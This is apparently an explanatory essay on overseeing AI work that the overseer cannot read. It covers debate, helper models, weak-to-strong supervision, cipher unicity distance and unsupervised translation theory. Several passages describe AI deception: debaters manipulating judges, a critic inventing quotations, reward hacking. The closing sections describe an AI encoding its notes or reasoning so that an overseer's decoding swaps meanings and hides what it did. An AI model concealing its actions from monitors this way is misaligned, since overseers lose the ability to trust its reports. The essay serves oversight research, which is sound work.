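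That is, she can make a statement that survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more alternating choices. With enough rounds, an efficient judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to contain far more problems than the judge could settle alone.

The result depends on an $H$ that reliably checks the last statement. If $H$ cannot parse the statements and returns the same verdict whatever they contain, the formula has the same value for every question, no matter how many rounds are added.

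Irving and colleagues ask whether people will understand the debates. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater, Alice, claims that a certain lemma contains the first mistake. The debate narrows to a single inference about "forgetful functors" and "left adjoints". The judge has never heard of either, but if the debaters agree that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, she can still work out that the left adjoint of a forgetful functor is unique.

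They admit that this will leave readers uneasy, and they say that whether people can play the game well enough is an empirical question. Their judge lacks some of the concepts, but she can read the words around the unfamiliar terms, such as "is", "of" and "unique", which give the inference its structure. She could not read those words in a proof written in Klingon.

### Why the dispute over "qapla" does not split

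Irving and colleagues illustrate a successful split with the task of counting the primes below some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number. The judge adds up the counts along the way and checks whether that number is prime, which is easy.

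The debaters could try the same with "qapla". Suppose the word appears in 1,024 passages, and Alice claims that 700 of them fit "great success" better than "minor success". Bob disputes her count for one half of the passages, then for a quarter, and after ten halvings they disagree about a single passage. Whether that passage fits "great success" depends on the words around "qapla", which the judge can't read because they are also Klingon. To settle what each of those words means, the debaters would have to turn to more passages, so unlike the prime-counting debate, this one doesn't end in something the judge can check.

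Irving and colleagues note that the debaters must be able to reveal part of the evidence, and that part must be genuine. Nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. In the Klingon debate, both sides can show the judge the genuine passage, but she still learns nothing from it about success. She could count how often "qapla" appears near some other word, but connecting such patterns to English is a separate problem.

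The debaters may not be able to produce the evidence anyway. A good Spanish-English translator does not remember every sentence that shaped her sense of a word, and a model's sense of "qapla" may be just as hard to trace. Irving and colleagues also worry that debate in general may work poorly when many weak pieces of evidence must be combined, because a debate follows only one line of argument.

One proposal for debate is to accept honest admissions of ignorance. The judge would reward a debater who shows that the question is too hard to settle in the time allowed. But she would then have to tell a justified admission from an excuse, and debate becomes useless if the models can plead ignorance about everything.

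### Dictionaries and a helper model

One reply to Christiano was to have the two debating models each write a complete English–Klingon dictionary. The judge would pick a Klingon passage at random and decide which dictionary better helped her understand it, perhaps after hearing the models argue about it. This gets around the lack of a checkable last step, because a wrong entry for one word should turn many passages into nonsense. A model might still manipulate the judge into choosing its dictionary.

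Christiano objected that repeating such debates throughout training would take too many resources, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows, so an English speaker with a Spanish dictionary is a mediocre translator. He also wanted a better test of whether an explanation helps, and proposed checking whether it lets a person predict the next word of the passage. With these changes, the dictionary becomes the helper model he had already suggested.

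The helper is a second model that developers train alongside the main one. It explains Klingon phrases in English to a person, who uses the explanations to guess the next word of a Klingon text. Developers adjust the helper to improve these guesses. They check each guess against the real text, so nobody needs to be bilingual. Once the helper is good enough, a person uses it to judge proposed translations, and developers use those judgements to train a translator.

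However, a helper can improve the guesses without explaining anything. Suppose the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could tell the person the word, or claim that the passage is about a spiky fruit that people put on pizza, even if it is a shopping list. Either hint would lead the person to guess correctly, and they could not tell that the second one was false.

To exclude such helpers, developers would need a prior, which is a way to rate how plausible each helper is before seeing how well it performs. The prior would have to favour helpers that explain what words mean. Christiano said there was no credible way to write down such a prior over complicated programs, and called the scheme a vague hope. He was a little more optimistic in his reply to the dictionary proposal, where he thought a crude preference for explaining terms might be enough for translation.

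In 2021 Christiano and two colleagues described a more general version of the problem, which they called "eliciting latent knowledge". In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the system's internal state might reflect the theft even though the picture looks normal. Developers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions from the internal state, but they can check its answers only in cases that people understand. An honest reporter would pass those checks, but so would one that says whatever a person watching the screen would believe. The two would differ only in cases that nobody could check.

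### Labels that are only sometimes right

Weak-to-strong generalisation assumes that overseers will make mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023) had a small model label examples and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model often became more accurate than its supervisor. The hope is that a strong model already has the relevant ability and that imperfect labels are enough to bring it out. The supervisor must still read each example to label it, and the method tacitly assumes that those labels are better than chance.

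Suppose training could teach the strong model either to explain Klingon words as it understands them or to give whichever explanation sounds most pleasing. Only examples where these two habits produce different explanations can help distinguish them. On each of these, the supervisor's yes/no label favours one habit or the other.

Let each label be right with probability $p$, and let the errors be independent. Count +1 for a right label and −1 for a wrong one. The average count per example is $p-(1-p) = 2p-1$, so after $n$ examples the total is around $n(2p-1)$. Chance moves the total up or down by roughly $\sqrt{n}$. The right habit stands out from the noise once $n(2p-1)$ is larger than $\sqrt{n}$, which gives

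$$n > \frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

| Share of labels that are right | Examples needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 55% | 100 |
| 51% | 2,500 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

If a supervisor labels each example correctly 75% of the time, a standard bound shows that 24 examples are enough to give a 95% probability that most of the labels are correct. At 55% accuracy, 600 examples are enough. Weak supervision can therefore work with a supervisor who is often wrong, as long as there are plenty of examples. It cannot work with a supervisor who cannot parse the material, because that supervisor is guessing.

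If nine in ten Burmese notices are safe, the county reviewer can be right 90% of the time without reading them, by labeling every one "safe". Her labels would not distinguish safe notices from dangerous ones. The $p$ in the formula therefore has to be measured on a set with equal numbers of safe and dangerous notices, where she would score 50%.

The calculation also fails if the supervisor's errors are not independent. A supervisor who always favours the more confident explanation keeps making the same mistake, and more examples reinforce that mistake in the model. If a supervisor consistently swapped the meanings of two words, their labels would train the model as quickly as perfect ones, but towards the wrong answer.

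Prover–verifier games train a strong model to write work that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions to maths problems, and a larger prover to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. They also trained the prover to write wrong solutions that fool the verifier, so that the verifier would improve. Elasky and colleagues describe the aim as legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

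Unlike the other methods, prover–verifier games do not presuppose that the work starts out legible. But they need a verifier that can learn to tell correct work from incorrect work. Kirchner and colleagues used maths problems with known answers for this, and nobody has known answers for "qapla". The result is also legible only to readers who resemble the verifier, so a prover trained to write for a Burmese-reading verifier would not help the county reviewer.

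### What the judges in debate experiments lacked

Researchers have tested debate with several kinds of limited judge, and most of the limits are on access to the material. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares two earlier studies with human judges. In the first, judges had limited time to see a short story, and debate did not make them more accurate. In the second, debate helped. The judge in that study "could not read the story at all", but only because the experimenters withheld it.

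*Writeup*, a progress report on debates between people, comes closer to the case where the judge lacks the needed concepts. Its judges ruled on physics puzzles, such as whether a water level rises when something melts. These puzzles were chosen partly because they use ideas that judges find unfamiliar and confusing. In informal debates, the dishonest side could often avoid committing to a definite position, and it steered the discussion away from the weak parts of its argument.

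In the 2026 experiments, the judges had access to everything but lacked facts or skill. Those in the study by Carro and colleagues lacked facts. They chose between two statements on a little-known subject, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then gave up. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Another group had a consultancy instead, in which a single model argues for one assigned answer and the judge asks it questions. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

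The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement might have come from guessing again. It still finished almost nine points above the consultancy group. Combining several people's answers after the debate, with more weight on the confident ones, worked even better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but the small Gemma-3-4B model fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be due to chance, and still scored well above the people. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps more when it gives judges information they lack than when it has to change their minds.

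Elasky and colleagues tested oversight by a judge less skilled than the model it was judging. The model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge saw both the problem and the solution. In one pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while the model could solve 62.5%.

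The judges' score was macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this score by about 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings, though one of those gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no measurable difference in the other two pairings. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rounds.

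In the pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts, judges in these pairings did their own checking at least 90% of the time when a critic was present. In one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did its own checking 67 to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16 to 31% of the time with one, because it summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. With only five pairings, this is a hypothesis more than a rule. If it holds, a critic would probably not help a judge who cannot read the work, since she can only summarise the critic's opinion.

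*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also limited the judge's skill, but used the judge's verdicts to train the solver. At its peak, the solver trained with debate answered 74.7% of new maths problems correctly, against 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The larger benefit was that the solver's accuracy held up as training continued, whereas it fell without debate.

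The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words because otherwise it won almost every time by writing at length. When they weakened the judge further, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them even though it had access to the solution. A judge who knows no Klingon could catch an invented quotation by comparing its symbols with those on the page, but she could not catch a false translation of a genuine phrase.

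*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) comes closest to using a judge who cannot read the content. Two models that can process images debated a question about a picture, and a text-only model judged the debate. The judge received each debater's written description of the picture and looked for claims that were irrelevant, implausible or inconsistent with that debater's own description. Adhikari and Lapata ran debates only on questions where the two models disagreed.

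The judge was right more often than its debaters. The strongest of the four, Qwen2.5-VL, was right in 55.0% of its disagreements before any discussion, and the judge was right in 60.5% of them after the debate. For the weakest, Molmo-O, the figures were 30.7% and 59.3%. The comparison with Qwen2.5-VL is the most informative because a judge who always sided with it would have scored 55.0%, so judging the arguments added 5.5 percentage points.

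This is evidence that a judge can learn something from a debate about material it cannot see, but the conditions were favourable. The debaters defended only answers they had chosen, so none had been told to lie. The judge was blind but otherwise capable, with more than four times as many parameters as each debater. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model could mislead such a judge with an invented description. Checking for contradictions would not expose a false description that is consistent throughout.

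No debate experiment appears to have tested a judge on a text in a language or code that the judge could not read. Such an experiment would be easy to set up. Two models could debate a question about a Burmese article before a judge who reads only English, quoting passages that a tool confirms are genuine. The experimenters could score the verdicts against a professional translation and compare them with the verdicts of a judge who sees no quotations. This would show whether quotations make a judge more accurate even when the judge cannot read them.

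### Where each method needs a reader

| Method | Point at which reading enters | Limitation tested or targeted | If the judge cannot parse the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Comparing two outputs | Skill, on tasks the judge could not perform | Random or superficial preferences, or no data |
| AI feedback on written principles | The AI judge reads the outputs; people read the principles | Skill, with a weaker model scoring maths | People cannot check how the AI judge applied the principles |
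| Step-by-step supervision | Marking each step | Skill, by making each judgement smaller | Every step is as unreadable as the whole |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Reading the reasoning | Access to reasoning behind an action | The monitor knows no more than it would without the reasoning |
| AI critiques | Checking the passage that the critic flags | Skill and time, with summaries and code | The judge can only take the critic's word |
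| Amplification | Splitting the question and combining the answers | Skill (targeted) | The person cannot split the question sensibly |
| Recursive reward modelling | Reading the assistants' reports | Skill (targeted) | The judge cannot check that the reports match the work |
| Debate | Assessing the last disputed statement | Access, facts, skill and, to some extent, concepts | The dispute never reaches a statement the judge can check |
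| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Labelling the examples | Skill, with a smaller model as supervisor | Labels are at chance, and no number of them is enough |
| Prover–verifier games | The verifier checks the solutions | Skill, with a small verifier | Training may make the work legible, if known answers exist |

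## Whether meaning can be recovered without a shared language

The judge in the "qapla" debate had no way to translate Klingon into English, so no amount of argument could help her. But codebreakers have read messages without the key, and scholars have deciphered scripts that nobody alive could read. They could do this because they had enough text and some idea of what it was likely to say. Theorists have since worked out how much of each a reader needs, and what a reader can achieve with neither if they can question the author and check the answers.

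### How much text a cipher needs

A simple substitution cipher replaces every A with one letter, every B with another, and so on. The key is the list of replacements, and there are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. A codebreaker with unlimited time could try them all and keep those that produce sensible English. If only one key remains, she has deciphered the message.

Many keys fit a short message. Suppose the sender shifts each letter of a five-letter word along the alphabet by a separate secret amount and gets WNAIW. The word could be RIVER, WATER or any other five-letter word, because some set of shifts turns each of them into WNAIW.

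Longer messages rule out wrong keys because English is redundant. An alphabet of 26 letters could carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits per letter, but English text carries only about 1.5 bits, since readers can partly predict each letter from the ones before it. The difference is the redundancy $D$, about 3.2 bits per letter. Of all the strings that are $L$ letters long, only a share of roughly $2^{-DL}$ is sensible English. Let $H(K)$ be the entropy of the key in bits, so that there are $2^{H(K)}$ equally likely keys. The number of wrong keys that produce sensible English by accident is then about

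$$2^{H(K)} \times 2^{-DL} = 2^{H(K)-DL}$$

This falls below one when the message is longer than

$$U = \frac{H(K)}{D}$$

Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* calls this length the unicity distance. For simple substitution, $H(K)$ is log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits, so the unicity distance is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. At 15 letters the formula gives 2⁴⁰ wrong keys, about a trillion, although many of them differ only in letters that the message does not contain. At 50 letters the expected number of wrong keys is less than 10⁻²¹.

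Shannon's own figure, from 1949, was about 30 letters, partly because he took log₁₀(26!) to be about 20. It is about 27, according to the editors' preface to his earlier memorandum, published by IACR, the cryptologists' research association. Shannon divided the logarithm by a redundancy of 0.7 decimal digits per letter. With the correct logarithm, his method gives 38 letters, and using the higher modern estimate of redundancy as well lowers the result to 28.

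An overseer can use the unicity distance to judge when a sensible reading is probably the right one, no matter who found it, but not to find the key. She must also know what kind of cipher she faces. Shannon suggested that a codebreaker who is unsure should count the type of cipher as part of the key, which makes the key longer, so more text is needed.

Above all, anyone trying to recover the meaning must be able to recognise a sensible message. Shannon thought this could usually be assumed, because only extreme errors about which messages are likely would change the result much. He made an exception for a message between "Martian invaders", because any guess about its likely content would be close to meaningless.

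Some ciphers have no unique solution. If the key is random and as long as the message, as in a one-time pad, every message of that length remains possible. Shannon also showed that for certain languages, a cipher with a limited key can leave several likely readings no matter how much text the codebreaker collects.

The county reviewer cannot hope to decode one page of Burmese from that page alone, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Burmese were simply English with each of 10,000 words replaced by another word. The key would be the list of replacements, with an entropy of log₂(10,000!), or about 118,000 bits. A word picked uniformly at random from 10,000 carries 13.3 bits, while an English word in running text carries perhaps 7 or 8, so the redundancy is about 6 bits per word. She would need some 20,000 words of Burmese (118,000 / 6), and a safety notice has a few hundred. Real Burmese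 is much harder, since its words and grammar do not correspond one-to-one to those of English. A large archive might make decoding possible.

### Old ciphers with recognisable answers

In the autumn of 2026, people with little training in codebreaking began solving historical ciphers with general-purpose AI models. One of them, the AI engineer Carter Church, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter gave troop positions in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters, and the model broke it in six hours, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Church asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the result. Tomokiyo said that by mid-October, AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list in about a month.

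Church had learned very little about codebreaking or the period, so he was overseeing work he could not have done himself. He told Live Science (*AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*) that he had not believed the model at first, but that its solution was "mechanically testable". Shannon's argument applies here, because a wrong key had almost no chance of producing coherent text that also fitted the history.

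In 1653 the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart ended a book with 64 numbers in two lines of 32. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how the model noticed that the book also contains 32 petitions. The first number in each line picks out a word in the first petition, the second number a word in the second petition, and so on. The first letters of those words spell a rhyming couplet that asks God to put Charles II on the throne, as Urquhart, a royalist, would have wanted.

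The model took 44 minutes to find the rule that produces this couplet. Sixty-four letters of English have about 205 bits of redundancy, so a solver would expect to try something like 2²⁰⁵ unrelated rules before one produced a coherent couplet by luck.

It then solved a longer cipher of Urquhart's, in which each of 285 numbers identifies a word on a different page of another book. This solution is less exact, because 44 of the 275 readable letters come from words one to three places away from the expected one, and the page numbers slip by one partway through. Each such allowance effectively adds to the key. Choosing which 44 letters to adjust, and moving each by up to three words in either direction, adds roughly 290 bits. But 275 letters have about 880 bits of redundancy, so the solution is still secure. If the solver could move every letter that far, this would add 2.8 bits per letter, nearly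 as much as the redundancy of English, and a determined solver could go a long way towards forcing a message out of the page.

Nine letters of the longer cipher, CONERTHTO, still make no sense. One commenter on a post by the security writer Schneier (2026) reported getting the same nine letters from scans of a 1652 copy of the book. The codebreaker David Oranchak commented in November that both solutions appear to be correct. Blog comments are usually weak evidence, but anyone with the books can repeat the check.

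These successes are a biased sample of unreadable texts. Jaff told the model to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers. Tomokiyo told The Straits Times that some of the remaining ciphers may stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data.

An AI assistant's translation of a Burmese page does not have the same guarantee. Church and Jaff could confirm that one short rule produced every letter, but the reviewer has no such rule and cannot tell whether the assistant treated each sentence the same way. An assistant that can write anything has, in effect, a key as long as the message. Its fluent English is therefore no evidence about the page's meaning, just as a sensible decryption of a one-time pad message is no evidence that the decryption is correct.

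### Translation with no parallel text

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) asked when a large collection of texts in an unknown language is enough to learn to translate it. They work with Project CETI, which studies sperm whale calls. No whale call comes with an English translation, and whales may have little in common with people in how or what they communicate.

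They first had to define a correct translation. They imagined a "mermaid" fluent in both English and whale, and counted a translation as correct if it matched hers. Where English lacks the words, she might write only "(something about echolocation)". Her translations define the ground-truth translator, written $f_\star$. A learner chooses among candidate translators $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for a candidate's settings and $\Theta$ is the set of all candidates. If $\mu$ describes how often each text $x$ occurs in the source language, a candidate's error is the share of texts on which it disagrees with the mermaid:

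$$\mathrm{err}(\theta) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big[f_\theta(x) \neq f_\star(x)\big]$$

Nobody can calculate this directly, because the mermaid is hypothetical. The learner relies instead on a prior $\rho$, which can come from a language model and assigns every English text a probability according to how plausible it is as a translation. In a test with GPT-3, "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" was about 13 times as likely as "I just ate a giant squid". With "A sperm whale said:" in front, the squid sentence was over 5,000 times as likely as the cheeseburger sentence.

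Given source texts $x_1,\dots,x_m$, the maximum-likelihood rule picks the candidate whose translations are most plausible when taken together:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta\in\Theta} \prod_{i=1}^{m} \rho\big(f_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

In the main theory, each candidate translator must give different texts different translations. Without a requirement like this, the rule could favour a translator that turned every text into a stock phrase such as "Hello".

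The rule works because errors tend to clash with one another or with known facts. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a whale that has just returned from a reef with many sea turtles. If a translator writes "ocean basin" for "reef" in the first paragraph but not in the second, the passage becomes about 10,000 times less likely than the correct translation. If the translator makes the same mistake throughout, the passage is still about 1,000 times less likely, presumably because turtles do not live in the deep ocean.

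Their simplest example uses Welsh. Suppose a learner has these sentences, with no indication of which ones correspond:

| Welsh | English |
|---|---|
| bwytaodd siarc siarc | sharks eat salmon |
| bwytaodd eog bennog | salmon eat herring |
| bwytaodd siarc eog | sharks eat sharks |
| | herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals) |

*Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so the two words probably match. Of the other Welsh words, only *siarc* occurs twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so it probably means "sharks". *Eog* appears in a sentence with *siarc*, so it is probably "salmon", and *bennog*, which appears in one with *eog*, is then "herring". The learner also finds that Welsh puts the verb first.

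This decoding depends on the sentence about sharks eating sharks. Without it, the Welsh describes a chain in which one animal eats a second and the second eats a third. The English contains two such chains, one from sharks to herring and one from salmon to mysidacea, and the learner could not tell which was meant. Even with the full example, the learner would get the tense of *bwytaodd* wrong, because it means "ate" and nothing in the sentences reveals that.

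### The two error bounds

The first bound treats each language as a network of this kind. Concepts are points, and each sentence reports a link between two of them. With at least 99% probability, the maximum-likelihood translator has an error of at most

$$O(A+B), \qquad \text{where} \quad A = \frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} \quad \text{and} \quad B = \sqrt{\frac{r\log n}{\alpha^2 m}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of concepts in the English network, $r$ is the number in the source language and $m$ is the number of source sentences. The average number of links per concept, $d$, roughly measures how much can be said in the language about each concept. The agreement $\alpha$ ranges from just above 0 to 1 and measures how far the two networks share links. The $O$ notation omits a constant.

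The term $B$ shrinks as the learner collects more text, halving when the number of sentences quadruples. More text does not reduce the term $A$, because it does not contain $m$. $A$ covers cases like the two food chains, where different parts of the network have the same shape and only richer connections or more common ground can separate them. Doubling $d$ halves $A$, while halving $\alpha$ quadruples it. Translating a complex language therefore requires less agreement with English than translating a simple one.

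The second bound drops the assumption that sentences have any structure. It relies on "common nonsense", meaning texts that are implausible in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". A random fraction $\alpha$ of texts is nonsense. Again with at least 99% probability,

$$\mathrm{err}(\hat\theta) = O\!\left(\frac{\ln|\Theta|}{\alpha\,\min(m,|T|)}\right)$$

$|\Theta|$ is the number of candidate translators and $|T|$ is the number of different texts in the source language, before nonsense is removed. A translator that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of texts turns a given text into nonsense with probability about $\alpha\varepsilon$, so it translates $m$ texts without producing any nonsense with probability about $e^{-\alpha\varepsilon m}$. Among $|\Theta|$ candidates, the expected number that are this inaccurate and still produce no nonsense is at most $|\Theta|e^{-\alpha\varepsilon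 m}$, which falls below one when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\ln|\Theta|/(\alpha m)$. This reasoning is close to Shannon's, with the number of candidates corresponding to the key and nonsense to redundancy.

With 100,000 candidate translators and a tenth of all texts nonsensical, for example, about 110 texts are enough to eliminate every translator that is wrong about everything. But the bound is useful only if the translator is simple compared with the language, because $\ln|\Theta|$ becomes too large when the candidates include every possible way of pairing texts with translations.

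Goldwasser and colleagues confirmed both patterns on small invented languages, one with ten words. These are models of translation rather than of real languages, and the paper presents them as a first step. The bounds guarantee only that the text contains enough information to find a good translator, and finding it could take an impractical amount of computing. The theory assumes that the correct translator is among the candidates and, in its basic form, that the prior never rules out a true translation.

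### Mistakes that stay plausible

Some mistakes go undetected because the translations remain plausible. Goldwasser and colleagues call these plausible ambiguities and give the example of a translator that swaps "left" and "right". Few texts become absurd after the swap, so the maximum-likelihood rule may not detect it. The rule may also fail to distinguish "great success" from "minor success" as the meaning of "qapla". The researchers note that some ambiguities can be resolved only with supervision, meaning some examples of correct translations.

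Small ambiguities can matter a great deal in a safety notice. If a translator swapped "clockwise" and "anticlockwise", its instructions for shutting off a gas valve would still be fluent and consistent across a thousand notices. A reviewer comparing the texts would miss the mistake, which a resident would soon discover by trying the instructions on a real valve.

The researchers suggest that millions of fluent translations, consistent with one another over time, would be a good sign that meaning had been recovered. They also describe two beings who converse through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural.

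In 2025 Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, three of the same researchers, proposed a way to test a translator without any correct translations for comparison. The translator handles a conversation one turn at a time, and a language model judges whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. A translator that invents plausible sentences should fail, since they would fit together equally well in any order. In trials on human and constructed languages, where correct translations did exist, the test largely agreed with conventional scores. The turns must be translated separately, because a translator with access to the whole conversation could invent a coherent one. The test would not detect a translator that consistently swapped left and right.

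### Getting help from a stranger

An overseer is often in a better position than someone overhearing whales, because she can ask the system questions. *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007) studies this case with two characters who can exchange signals but don't know each other's language. Alice is an extraterrestrial with unlimited computing power, and Bob has an ordinary computer and a hard yes-or-no problem to solve.

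Suppose Alice takes "left" to mean "right", "clockwise" to mean "counter-clockwise", and so on through every related word. She and Bob could have a conversation that made perfect sense to both of them, and nothing either said would expose the difference. Juba and Sudan therefore count communication as successful if Bob gets the right answer to his problem, even if he doesn't learn what Alice's words mean.

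Factoring illustrates their enumeration argument. Suppose Bob wants two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 391. He guesses an interpreter, a short program that turns his question into signals for Alice and her reply into numbers. He then multiplies the numbers to check them. If he gets 13 and 30, the product is 390 and he tries another program, but 17 and 23 are a correct answer whether or not the program captured what Alice meant. He tries programs from shortest to longest and limits the time he gives each, so that a program that never finishes doesn't stall the search.

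Bob cannot check answers to the hardest problems in the theorem with one multiplication, but he can test them with an interactive proof, a series of partly random questions that is very likely to expose a false claim. Such proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class that an efficient judge can settle through debate. Bob can therefore solve any PSPACE problem with the help of any sufficiently powerful and helpful Alice. Outside PSPACE, he has no reliable check. Juba and Sudan prove that for each possible Bob there is then some Alice who misleads him, even though she would help a person who knew her language.

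Alice is "helpful" if at least one efficient Bob would get the right answers from her, whatever she and her questioner had already said to each other. This excludes an Alice who stays silent, and one who reverses her answers according to secret coin tosses. Bob does not have to trust Alice, because whoever she is, the probability that he accepts a wrong answer is at most one third, and he can reduce it by repeating the test.

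The drawback is that Bob's search time can double with each extra bit in the shortest working interpreter, because there are $2^k$ programs of $k$ bits. Juba and Sudan show that no cleverer method avoids this in general, unless Bob turns out to be able to solve PSPACE problems easily on his own. Their proof uses an Alice who ignores every message that does not begin with a secret password. If the password is 40 bits long, Bob may have to try about a trillion passwords. The imaginary word list for Burmese had 118,000 bits, far too many for this kind of search.

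### Sensing progress

In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2008) extended the result from hard problems to goals in general. In one of their examples, a computer tries to use an unfamiliar printer. Its real goal concerns the printer's state, which it cannot observe, so it needs a related goal that it can check, such as getting the right page to come out. They showed that, under some technical conditions, Bob can achieve a goal without a common language if and only if he can verify a suitable related goal.

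In later work with Oded Goldreich, they relaxed this requirement so that the user needs only a signal of progress towards the goal. The signal must not stay positive while the user is failing, and the user must have at least one way of behaving that leads to both success and a positive signal. The camera in the diamond example would not qualify, since a thief could tamper with it.

The county reviewer would struggle to find a suitable signal. She wants residents to leave flooded heaters alone until a technician has inspected them. She could ask the gas utility whether inspection requests rose after the notice went out, but by then some residents might have followed a bad instruction. The answer could help her improve the next notice, but it would come too late to justify approving this one.

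Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, dealt with the cost of the search. A server, their new name for the helper, usually expects certain kinds of user, and a user has some idea of what servers expect. Let $Q(\omega)$ be the probability that the server gives to a user who follows protocol $\omega$, and $P(\omega)$ the probability that the user gives to it. Their agreement is

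$$a(P,Q) = \sum_{\omega} \min\{P(\omega),\,Q(\omega)\}$$

The agreement $a$ is 1 if the two sets of expectations are identical and 0 if they do not overlap at all. The user can succeed in a time that grows only polynomially with $T/a$, where $T$ is the average time the server needs with the users it expects. Even an agreement of one in a hundred may make the search practical. Laptops do something similar when they detect whether a newly connected USB device is a printer or a memory stick.

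On this account, a password is an obstacle mainly when the server is designed to keep people out. This is encouraging for an overseer whose AI system learned from human writing and has no reason to hide, because its ways of communicating probably overlap a good deal with hers. The account doesn't help her with a system that is trying to exclude her.

### Indeterminacy and charity

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine posed a similar problem by imagining a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing cannot settle which, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate "same", and could adjust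 that translation to suit either answer.

Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers do and still conflict, and that there would be no fact about which was correct. If he was right, two equally fluent mermaids might disagree, and the ground-truth translator in the theory of Goldwasser and colleagues would be partly a matter of choice. For an overseer, this is less dangerous than the left-and-right swap. Residents would do the same things whether a notice was translated as being about heaters or undetached parts of heaters, but acting on a translation that swapped left and right would have different results.

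Donald Davidson asked how interpretation could start when working out what people mean requires knowing what they believe, and vice versa. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), he proposed the principle of charity, assuming that speakers are mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. The prior in the theory of unsupervised translation is similar, since it favours translators that make the source texts sensible.

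Charity may be unavoidable for someone learning a language, but it can hide what an overseer is looking for. Suppose the Burmese notice should tell residents not to relight a flooded heater, but the "not" is missing. A translator that applies one fixed rule to every text has learned the Burmese for "not" from thousands of other sentences, so its English version will also lack the "not". A translator that adapts freely to context may put the "not" back because the notice makes more sense with it, and the reviewer would then miss the error.

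### Authors who want to be misread

Davidson's interpreter starts from sentences that speakers sincerely hold to be true. Codebreakers also benefit from a kind of sincerity, since the sender of a cipher is usually writing to a friend. But decoding recovers only what the author wrote, which may be false. If Napoleon's officials had filled the letter of 1809 with false troop positions in case the enemy captured it, the correct key would have produced those false positions. An overseer who has decoded an AI system's messages can at least check their claims as she would any others.

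The problem is worse if the author deliberately leads the reader to the wrong translation. Goldwasser and colleagues explain why their theory does not cover this case. A simplified version of their second model requires the possible mistranslations to be fixed before chance determines which texts are plausible. Otherwise, an adversary who knew which texts were plausible could swap them with one another, making the translations badly wrong but exactly as plausible as before.

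Suppose an AI system writes notes in its own code, and its overseer decodes them by looking for the most sensible reading. "The pump was inspected" and "the pump was replaced" are both ordinary entries in a maintenance log. To conceal which had happened, the system could use the two expressions in ways that led the overseer's method to swap their meanings. More notes would help only if the lie eventually conflicted with something the overseer knew. Goldwasser and colleagues expect a mistranslator to get caught in a "web of deceit", but they are considering translators that must sustain a false story across a great many texts about a world the reader knows well. A capable system that could predict the overseer's expectations could choose lies that avoid such conflicts, and might need only one. The same danger applies to a model's encoded reasoning if the model has information that a monitor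 is trying to decode it.

Juba and Sudan's result is the only one of these that still works when the author is hostile, because Bob accepts only what he has checked. He can accept the factors 17 and 23 from an Alice who wishes him harm, but he cannot rely on her explanation of what her other messages mean, since he has no calculation to test it.

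## Overseers who rely on a translation

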